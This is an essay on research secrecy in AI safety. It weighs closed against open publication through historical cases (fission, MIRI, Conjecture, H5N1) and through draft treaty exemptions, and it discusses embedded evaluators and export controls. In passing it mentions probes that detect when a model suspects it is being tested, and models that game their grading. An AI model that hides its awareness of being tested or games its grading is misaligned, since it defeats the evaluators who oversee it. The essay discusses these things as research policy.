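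In 1939, physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission from spreading. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had published evidence that January that neutrons could split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained it as fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split nucleus released enough new neutrons to split others. He asked colleagues in the United States and France to keep their measurements of these neutrons private. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in March and April. That one refusal was enough to end the attempt, and the Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army about the possibility of a new explosive.

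A second attempt at secrecy in 1940 went better. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard pressed them not to publish, and they reluctantly agreed. That summer, American scientists also set up a committee through which journals could hold back papers on fission. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German programme instead relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, since cost also influenced the choice. But the American result would at least have given the Germans a reason to check his measurement.

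The physicists succeeded when they withheld a specific measurement, few laboratories could make it, and everyone who had it agreed to keep it secret. Few findings about AI meet all three conditions. The physicists' silence also alerted Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist. In 1942 he noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

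## Would closed research serve safety better than open research?

The American physicists who kept their graphite measurement secret in 1940 were not required to by law. AI safety researchers can make the same choice, and they have argued for years about whether they should. Closed research means sharing results only within one organisation or a chosen group. It doesn't require a regulator to classify papers, but it leaves the decision to researchers and their employers, who may have reasons for secrecy other than safety.

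### How much to keep private

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake asked people to stop publishing almost all ideas about AI, and wanted alignment researchers to discuss them only in private, with colleagues they trust. Leake argued that researchers should ask whether an idea would speed up alignment more than capabilities. Leake thought the answer was almost always no, because many more people work on capabilities, they have more money, and an aligned superintelligence would, Leake expected, be harder to build than an unaligned one. Leake conceded that no infrastructure existed for sharing research privately, and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves for now.

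One commenter replied by supposing that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and that everyone is equally able. If all the safety researchers switched to capability research, they would make up one eleventh of the field, or 9 percent. Their safety work has a different aim, so it should contribute much less than that to capabilities. If closing safety research slowed it by half, safety progress would fall by 50 percent to slow capabilities by less than 9 percent. By the break-even condition, that is a very bad trade. It would be a good one only if safety research advanced capabilities more than research designed to do so. Another commenter offered RLHF as an example, but the first doubted that it was one.

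Other critics thought Leake overrated ideas. Capability researchers hear too many ideas to try them all, so they ignore most that lack strong evidence or a respected advocate. Knowing which ideas work is much more valuable. On this view, a speculative forum post is nearly harmless, and the risk begins when somebody tests a training trick and shows that it saves compute. Lawrence Chan said people should reconsider publishing such a result, but also that safety researchers who go out of their way to test such a trick should notice that they are doing capability research.

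Nate Soares would close off much less research than Leake would. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he proposes a network across organisations whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to push the capabilities frontier. He expects that if interpretability makes enough progress to matter, researchers will come across serious capability improvements and have to go private before they have made AI safe. He also thinks campaigners for secrecy should start with openly published capability research, long before interpretability.

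Commenters suggested that a network for sharing research privately could use non-disclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet. One participant in the 2023 debate about publishing interpretability findings wanted people to set this up early, because organisations need time to build trust and may have little of it left when a dangerous result appears. A commenter under Soares's post argued that the researchers who stop publishing would be the ones who worry about alignment. People who expect alignment to take care of itself would then do more of the open research and might build the fastest-improving systems.

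Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, prefers openness. He wants a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and he accepts that this rules out "do no harm" as a standard. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps capability researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models. He thinks indirect effects are too hard to trace and that newcomers worry about them far too much. He also thinks that choosing what to research matters more than deciding who sees the results, and that a project whose results would be harmful to publish was probably the wrong project. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, also thought it was often better not to do such work at all.

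This would reduce the number of secrets, but researchers would have to judge the risk before they start, when they know least about what they will find. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied how models learn from a prompt, and the H3 architecture would have been hard to foresee from there.

### Differential publishing

Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had started the 2023 debate by proposing differential publishing. They thought no general rule could settle whether to publish interpretability research, because results differ so much. In outline, their scheme works like this:

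1. The researchers estimate how much a result would help alignment and how much it could advance capabilities.
2. If it has little potential for capabilities, they publish it widely.
3. If it has a lot, they first show it only to a small number of trusted people and organisations.
4. They choose a channel with the right readership. A typical post on an alignment forum reaches few people, most of them interested in safety, but a popular thread on social media can carry the same post to a wide academic audience.

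Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few publication decisions to account for most of the total effect, so a record of harmless minor papers is weak evidence that a major one would be harmless.

Suppose a team builds a probe that detects when a model suspects it is being tested. While studying the parts of the model involved, the team notices that many attention heads duplicate each other. Leaving the duplicates out from the start of training saves 20 percent of the compute. Under differential publishing, the team would publish the probe and tell only a trusted circle about the compute saving.

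How well closed research works depends on how many people share the secret and how reliably each of them keeps it. Conjecture, an alignment company, calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 21 percent (0.95^30). At 99 percent each, it is 74 percent.

Suppose also that publishing the detector brings safety research forward by 30 days and capabilities by 1 day, and that the compute saving does nothing for safety but brings capabilities forward by 20 days if it gets out. In the table, a day of safety progress is worth the same as a day of capability progress.

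| What the team does | Chance that the saving gets out | Net gain for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 100% | 9 days |
| Publishes the detector, tells 30 people who are each 95% reliable | 79% | 13 days |
| Publishes the detector, tells 30 people who are each 99% reliable | 26% | 24 days |
| Publishes the detector, tells 5 people who are each 95% reliable | 23% | 24 days |
| Publishes nothing and tells nobody | 0% | 0 days |

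With these numbers, total secrecy is the worst policy, because nobody else gets the detector. Differential publishing is much better than full publication if the circle is small or very reliable, but only slightly better if it is large and only ordinarily reliable. The table leaves out the timing of leaks, though a leak after two years would do less harm than one after two weeks.

The first step is the hardest in practice. The biggest past innovations gave larger benefits as compute increased, so the team would want to test its saving on a large model. Few others besides the frontier developers could run that test, and those developers are also best placed to exploit the result. The two halves may also be hard to separate. Other researchers can't check the detector unless they know which parts of the model it reads, and a careful reader may find the duplicates by looking there.

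### Who can use a published result?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker gains from a paper only if they can apply it and would not have got the knowledge anyway. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it.

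The same conditions apply to defenders, but defenders also need enough people to work on a solution, a solution that works, and a practical way to spread it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a method in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Many misuses of AI are more like the lock problem. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security, on balance, in a significant fraction of cases.

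They focused mainly on deliberate misuse and left out the general benefits of science. But an appendix suggests the reasoning also applies to people who use a technology carelessly, which is closer to the worry about capability externalities. In the example, frontier developers might well have found the compute saving on their own, and hobbyists couldn't afford to use it at scale. The Goldilocks zone would mostly contain companies a little behind the frontier, which also depend more on shared methods. Many outside safety researchers are in a Goldilocks zone too, because they could use the detector but might never have had the models or compute to develop it.

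Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF relied partly on a similar argument, that others would have developed it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is sensible for a field that can coordinate, but a researcher who follows it alone may give up the benefits of publishing and delay the discovery by only a few months.

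Researchers can also divide a result by form instead of topic. An insight is most useful to strong teams that had narrowly missed it, code to weaker teams, and a trained model to people who can't afford to train one. In 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions at first, because people might use them to mass-produce fake text, then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back was futile. OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, through an online service, so people could use it without having a copy.

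In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane studied both episodes through 42 interviews with people in AI research. He found some minor successes at changing how researchers share their work, but slow progress overall and resistance from the research community. Those attempts mostly concerned software and models. Ideas are harder to control, because a company can shut down an online service but can't make people forget an insight.

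### Openness and the length of the lead

Openness can also affect safety without any misuse, because it changes how closely developers compete. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. A developer with only a short lead can't pause to make its system safe.

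Suppose a developer needs six months of extra safety work after its system is otherwise ready. If closed research has given it a nine-month lead, it can do the work and still finish three months ahead. If open research has cut the lead to two months, a rival that skips the work will finish four months earlier. Similarly, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use a safety method that makes its system slower without falling behind. Closed capability research could therefore help safety even if it doesn't slow the leader. This depends on the leader choosing to use its lead for safety, and on secrecy lengthening the lead more than the competition to build on one another's products shortens it.

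Bostrom reached a different conclusion about safety methods, calling openness about them "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities, because they get less objective feedback on it, so outside criticism should help safety more. Outsiders may also care more about the public benefit than employees do. His condition is difficult to meet, because interpretability findings can reveal a good deal about how to improve a model.

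He also considered starting open and closing later, much as Soares did for interpretability. Whatever researchers publish early will probably have spread anyway by the time the race is close. But a developer that can close whenever it likes can't use openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for being open.

### MIRI's closed programme

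MIRI tried closed research on a large scale. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares gave several reasons for keeping most new results internal, including the time researchers spend explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. Another reason was that openness had made MIRI's researchers censor themselves, avoiding some lines of thought because they hadn't worked out whether these might advance AI capabilities. At retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, people reported thinking more freely.

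This complicates the argument that fear of speeding up AI keeps alignment researchers away from promising topics, because secrecy might remove that fear rather than cause it. But MIRI's evidence was its researchers' own impression that they could think more freely, which doesn't show that they made more progress.

Soares also explained why MIRI could not just publish the safe results. He compared interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but does not make the calculation faster, with probability theory, which turned out to be central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He said MIRI should share results like interval arithmetic as widely as possible. But MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its insights would resemble, so it expected some very long delays before publication.

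Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment, if only because it would generate data about the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

The results were poor. MIRI's main programme, begun in 2017, looked for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their focus. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory, and he did not mention secrecy. Some staff left, and by 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top priority. A MIRI employee later wrote that a research push in 2020 and 2021, possibly part of the same programme, had been the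 right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee thought MIRI's earlier theoretical research on agents, much of it public, had been a great success.

Secrecy did not necessarily cause the failure. The programme was very speculative, and open research of that kind usually fails too. MIRI may also have published its more mature ideas and withheld its riskier ones. Clark's experiment had one subject and no control group.

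Secrecy did make the failure less useful to other people. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what its researchers tried or why it didn't work. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, so other teams could learn from them. Teams that couldn't see MIRI's closed research might spend years repeating it. One forum commenter worried that, without regular results, outsiders might learn only after five years that MIRI had been losing faith in its research all along. MIRI ended up announcing the failure two years after making the research private.

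### Rules for keeping secrets

Conjecture's more formal policy, published in 2022, divides projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only named groups may know about a private one, and staff may discuss a public one with anybody. Each secret or private project has a list of who knows about it. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Employees can ask for secret status, and the chief executive, who also coordinates the handling of dangerous information, must justify a refusal.

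A project is much harder to reopen than to close. A secret project can become private only if everyone on it and the coordinator agree. Before it can become public, the members also have to consult trusted outsiders and get strong support. One reader noticed that each person who learns a secret gains a veto over releasing it, so the most widely known secrets would be the hardest to publish. Wartime patent secrecy orders were also easier to start than to end.

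Another reader expected that if a team had to wait for a busy coordinator every time it wanted to consult a colleague, people would later find that the policy had delayed the project by two months. This reader wanted the coordinator to treat quick replies as part of the job. Conjecture itself worried about loneliness, because many of its employees were young immigrants who socialised mostly with each other and talked mostly about work. The company thought that stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak, so it considered giving everyone at least one project that wasn't secret.

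Conjecture wrote the policy to stop dangerous capability insights from spreading, and shared it so that others could use it and hold the company to it. A reader asked how it was working after six months, but realised that Conjecture might struggle to answer without leaking sensitive information.

A company can use similar rules for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One employee said the company had stopped a paper that found its Gemini model less capable or less safe than rivals, and had stopped another, on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation.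 A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities.

If the employee's account is right, neither paper was a plausible threat to the world. Comparing the safety of two chatbots does almost nothing to help a rival build a stronger one. Safety researchers who support closed research because of catastrophic risk would want to publish this kind of paper, but a company protecting its reputation has an incentive to withhold it.

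### Letting a few outsiders in

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to keep their research closed while letting chosen outsiders inspect it. Bostrom had suggested a similar kind of partial openness in 2017, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and oversee its plans.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask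 for delays.

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating is an early example of what such access can achieve. METR could study internal data that no outsider would otherwise have seen, and it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Without access, the public would have had only Anthropic's version. But readers can't properly check METR's estimate because of Anthropic's redactions, so they have to trust METR instead. This is better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but it is a much weaker check than publication.

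Embedded assessors also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

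Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the communications. But even if OpenAI is right, the case shows a weakness of closed research. An employee who isn't sure what they may tell an assessor, and could lose their job over a mistake, will probably say less. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Clear written rules about what staff can share with assessors would help, and a company could adopt them without publishing anything more.

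### A secret with a known remedy

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

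Secrecy is much easier to justify here than for most interpretability findings. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a remedy exists but spreads slowly, because organisations everywhere have to replace old software and equipment. The two companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers immediately and defenders only slowly. Defenders don't need the methods, since they can switch to the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones.

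Some checking was possible despite the secrecy. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States. An agency can vouch for such a result because experts can test whether an attack works. Few safety findings are as easy to confirm. An agency shown a secret method for detecting deception in AI models would still have to find out whether it works on models nobody has built yet.

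The secret may not last long. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests a third could, and other developers now know there is something to find. The GCHQ mathematicians had given no hints, and they had years before outsiders caught up. But even a year or two of secrecy would let many organisations switch. By contrast, if a company withholds a capability insight, such as a cheaper way to train models, no patch would make it safe to publish later.

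### Who gains when only the developers know?

Closed research can mean different things depending on who has access to it. The table compares who learns of a result that helps both safety and capabilities.

| Arrangement | The developer's own capability researchers | Rival developers | Outside safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soares's network | No, if members keep their promise | No | Members only |
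| Company secrecy | Yes | No | No |
| Company secrecy with embedded assessors | Yes | No | A few, who can publish only part of it |

Soares wanted to keep dangerous insights away from people who would use them to make AI more capable. Company secrecy leaves the insights with those people and excludes most safety researchers. For anyone who fears frontier developers most, this is close to the worst arrangement, because the company with the strongest models benefits from the insights and nobody outside can check how it uses them.

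It is uncertain how much a company's capability researchers learn from its safety team. During the 2023 debate, one participant guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company. Another thought the team chose its own research and that any influence came through hiring and culture. A third view was that the team would be happy to make models much better understood without making them smarter, while the company also valued the chance of a capability edge. None of them had inside evidence, but under all three accounts capability researchers could still hear about useful results in casual conversation.

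There are still good reasons to let the developers know first. They train the most dangerous models, so a safety method does the most good when they use it, and they can test it at full scale. Keeping a result inside one company also avoids helping its rivals catch up, which preserves any lead the company might use to work on safety. Bostrom's argument supports this kind of secrecy if the leader is careful, but a longer lead for a careless company leaves fewer people able to stop it.

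Secrecy also concentrates power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people are justifiably afraid of letting a few people create AI with human-level general abilities and determine its values. Bostrom thought closed development would disproportionately favour large groups, because each group would have to make every discovery itself. For example, a university team that could add one idea to published research couldn't reproduce all of a frontier developer's private work.

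A developer could reduce these problems by publishing its safety results promptly and keeping its capability results from everyone who doesn't need them, including most of its own staff. Conjecture designed its lists of named individuals to restrict access in this way. Such restrictions would hinder a frontier developer far more, because it would be withholding cheaper training methods from the people it pays to look for them. Embedded assessors could check whether a developer followed this policy. METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, is already close to the kind of cross-organisation membership Soares had in mind, but its staff can share what they learn only after each company has decided what to redact.

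## Could a ban exempt safety research?

When research is closed, companies decide what outsiders may read about safety. A law could take that decision away from them by restricting capability research and exempting safety research. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues exempts narrow applications such as drug discovery, but not safety research. Whether a safety exemption would work depends on how many safety papers would need it and whether officials could tell those papers from capability research.

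### Six papers under Article VIII

Article VIII restricts improvements to general-purpose AI training that would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to reach it. It sets no numerical threshold for the increase or the reduction, and it gives no examples of how the test applies to safety papers. All six verdicts in the table are therefore the writer's own interpretation, and officials could reasonably disagree with several of them.

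| Kind of paper | Example | Would Article VIII restrict it? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | Olsson and colleagues on induction heads | No, because it proposes no training method | Instructions for building a better network |
| Probe used as a training reward | Prasad and colleagues on hallucinations | Borderline | Evidence that probes can grade many other tasks |
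| Fix for models that game their grading | The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* | Probably, if it works on many kinds of task | A fix that only removes leaked answers from one test |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | *PropensityBench* | No, because it measures models and doesn't train them | New ways to get more ability out of a model |
| Method for supervising stronger models | AI critics that find errors people miss | Yes, if it works well | Evidence that it fails |
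| Theory of agents | MIRI's public work on agents | No | A concrete recipe for more efficient learning |

The circuit analysis is an easy case even though it led to H3 within ten months. A regulator could have approved the paper on induction heads and then considered H3 separately, since H3 is a design for a new model. Regulators who judge each paper by its own contents can still stop the capability researcher who takes the next step, but only where the ban applies. A secret laboratory could read the circuit analysis and build H3 without telling anyone.

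Officials would probably approve publication of the probe paper if they looked only at the finished model, since Gemma became no more capable in general. But they might restrict the paper if they considered the cost of developing the next model, because probes are such a cheap way to grade.

The supervision method is the most awkward case. Developers can use reinforcement learning only on work that a person or a program can grade. If a new method let them reliably grade work too difficult for people to judge, they could train models on that work. That is almost literally a step "toward superintelligent performance", so the better the method works for safety researchers, the more clearly Article VIII restricts it. Researchers could still publish evidence that such a method fails. Over time, the public record would contain mostly failures, and anyone using it to decide when to end the halt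 would underestimate what the field had achieved.

Theory is hard to classify because nobody can test its effect on a model. Article VIII also covers approaches other than machine learning, and Scher and colleagues list brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms among those that governments might restrict later. A theorist who published a paper legally could therefore be barred from publishing a follow-up a year later.

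On this reading, three of the six kinds of paper need no exemption. Under the commentary's broader wording, only the evaluation would be reasonably safe from the ban.

### Exemption by purpose

The simplest exemption would cover any research intended to improve safety. Researchers would claim it by stating their purpose, and an agency would challenge the claims it didn't believe. Nobody would have to predict what a paper might lead to. Courts often judge people's intentions, and they could look at who paid for the work, who employed the researchers and what the researchers chose to measure.

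A company could abuse this exemption without lying, for example by describing a better way to train coding agents as work on reward hacking. RLHF would have qualified too, since Christiano developed it for safety reasons. The exemption would therefore protect much of the research that supporters of a ban worry about most.

Lawmakers could limit the exemption to organisations that don't sell AI. But that would exclude safety teams at frontier developers, who have the best access to dangerous models, and a company could still pay a nonprofit to do the research it wanted.

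### Exemption by measured effect

Alternatively, an agency could exempt any paper whose method has little effect on capabilities. It would test a reference model before and after applying the method and compare the change with a fixed limit. Researchers could run the same test before submitting a paper. The agency would have to choose the models, benchmarks and limit in advance.

Small gains also add up. Suppose the limit is a 10 percent saving in compute. If seven papers each save 10 percent and the savings combine, developers need only 0.9^7, or 48 percent, of the original compute. One team could deliberately split a large discovery into seven papers, or seven teams could produce the same result by accident. A team could also submit a weakened version of its method and let readers work out how to strengthen it.

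The agency's most informative test of a new method would be a very large training run, because some of the biggest past innovations saved more compute at larger scales. Article IV prohibits such runs unless the treaty's technical body authorises an exception. Even with an exception, the agency might have to train the kind of model the treaty is meant to prevent to find out whether the paper was too dangerous to publish.

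The agency would have nothing to test in a circuit analysis or a theory of agents, so it would have to exempt such work automatically or judge it some other way.

### Exemption by review

A panel of experts could instead read each paper before publication. Article VIII begins to set up such a system by letting researchers ask the Research Controls division whether their work is restricted and requiring the division to respond. Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe, citing the fines and prison terms in American nuclear law. A researcher who is 95 percent sure that a paper is legal might still not risk prison to publish it, so an official answer in advance would be valuable. But Article VIII sets no deadline for the answer and gives the researcher no appeal.

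Reviewers can consider things that a formula leaves out, and they can ask authors to remove one section instead of blocking a whole paper. However, they have to predict how other people will use a result. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 safety papers are dangerous, and that reviewers recognise 8 of them but also mistakenly hold back 10 percent of the harmless papers. They would hold back 107 papers, 99 of them harmless, and still let two dangerous ones through. Any review for rare dangers has this problem unless the reviewers make very few mistakes.

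Authors could get a capability finding through review by describing it in dull terms and leaving out its most useful application. Reviewers could also exploit their early access to other people's results. They would need to understand frontier AI, so many would probably come from the companies with the most to gain from that access.

The draft agreement also creates a diplomatic problem, because every member state has a representative in the Research Controls division, which also receives reports of accidental discoveries under Article IX. An American researcher who asked the division whether a finding was too dangerous to share might therefore be sharing it with the Chinese government, and vice versa. The division would need rules about which of its own staff could see a submission.

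A sensible law would probably combine these designs. It could list kinds of work that are always exempt, such as evaluations, evidence that a safety method fails, and analyses that contain no training method. Researchers with a new training method would take the measured test, and the panel would read only papers with unclear results. Purpose would matter least, perhaps only in deciding how severely to punish an honest mistake.

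### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the main American precedent for restricting knowledge that private researchers produce. It classified all information about building atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power as Restricted Data, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it was safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because an idea can be secret from the moment somebody has it, even if they have never worked for the government. Scher and colleagues cite this law as a precedent for Article VIII.

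The born-secret rule classifies information by subject alone, so research with a peaceful purpose is not exempt. This soon caused difficulties for nuclear power, and in 1954 Congress changed the law so that private companies could access some of the data. Research on fusion power had similar difficulties for longer. The physics of compressing fuel with lasers overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs, and the United States kept much of this research secret until 1993.

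The best-known test of the rule began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified publications and interviews to show that secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about nuclear weapons. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily banned publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would restrict the magazine's freedom for a time.

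The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper published a letter by an amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

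The rule has probably worked better than this episode suggests, because governments have kept many details of weapon design secret for decades. But few private researchers work on nuclear weapons, and nobody can build a weapon without scarce materials. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it's harder to ban broad areas of research when people in private companies already have the knowledge.

### Research that people intend to publish

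American export controls draw a line that is easier to apply. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. President Reagan directed in 1985 that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required secrecy, the government was to classify the research formally.

Today's export controls generally don't apply to technology that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A university can lose this exemption by accepting a contract that lets the sponsor forbid publication. Officials can therefore usually tell whether research is exempt by reading the contract, without predicting what anyone will do with the results.

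This line has lasted for four decades, although researchers can misjudge it. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. The freedom of ordinary university research did not cover his work because the project's contract restricted the data.

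A publication ban could not copy this rule, because the rule protects research that is intended for publication, but it could adopt the underlying presumption that research is unrestricted until a named official formally classifies it. Among other tools, Scher and colleagues recommend using the American rule on "deemed exports", under which somebody who shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may need an export licence. As long as the exclusion stands, the deemed-export rule would not cover most open university research on AI.

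### The H5N1 papers

The closest precedent for reviewing finished safety papers comes from influenza research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for, but the same results could help somebody make a dangerous virus.

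In December 2011, an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments. The plan was to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a practical and legal way to do it. In March 2012, the board read revised versions and heard new information about the risks and benefits. It then supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

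The reviewers reversed their decision in about four months, and a third of them still disagreed about one of the papers. The new information was relevant and the authors had clarified their work, so the reversal doesn't mean that the review failed. But these were two papers on a well-defined danger, and the board could spend months on them. A panel that had to judge hundreds of AI papers a year would have much less time for each.

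The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to the American journal *Science*. European law exempted basic scientific research, and his institution argued that the exemption applied. A Dutch court disagreed in 2013 and read the exemption narrowly. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the exemption applied. Safety researchers who relied on a vaguely worded exemption could face the same uncertainty, and they might have committed a crime if a court read it narrowly.

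Biologists have had more success with rules based on the experiment itself. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. These ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In March 2012 the American government adopted a policy of reviewing projects that involved both one or more of 15 pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. Officials could apply much of that test before the work began. AI has no obvious equivalent list, because safety researchers and capability researchers use the same models and often run the same experiments on them.

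### China's exemption for public technology

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries asked for comments on proposed export controls for 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The proposal exempts AI technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers.

According to the journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the controls would restrict the core technology of a large model if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the parameter limit and, because it is closed, gets no exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It would still be exempt because DeepSeek has published all its weights.

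New open-source releases would get easier treatment instead of a full exemption. A ministry spokesperson says in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that they would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as a company applies. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies and judge for themselves whether they are covered. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by October 22, according to an account linked to state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

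Officials can check whether something is public much more easily than they can predict its effects. The United States made nearly the same distinction in January 2025, when it announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted open models. It dropped the rule that May, shortly before companies had to comply, so the rule has no track record. China's version is too new to have one.

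But both rules were designed to control who gets a country's private technology, and their exemption for published material gives companies a reason to publish. A developer can avoid applying for licences by releasing its model to everyone. Under a publication ban, the same exemption would reward anyone who published a forbidden result before officials could stop it.

A ban could still exempt everything that was public before it began. Article VIII has no such clause, and it forbids teaching Banned Research, so a lecturer couldn't be certain that a course on today's training methods would stay legal. Exempting work made public before a fixed date would remove that doubt and protect the existing literature on interpretability, but it wouldn't cover new safety findings.

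### Free speech in the United States

An American publication ban would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects scientific writing as well as political opinion. Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, an order that stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers keep printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

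The judge in the *Progressive* case thought an article on the hydrogen bomb might meet that standard. A paper on training AI would be less likely to meet it, because the feared harm is some years away and depends on what many other people do. Advocates of a ban could answer that a court can't wait for the danger to become immediate if everyone might die. A judge who shared their view of superintelligence might accept this, but the government would have to prove a forecast that experts disagree about.

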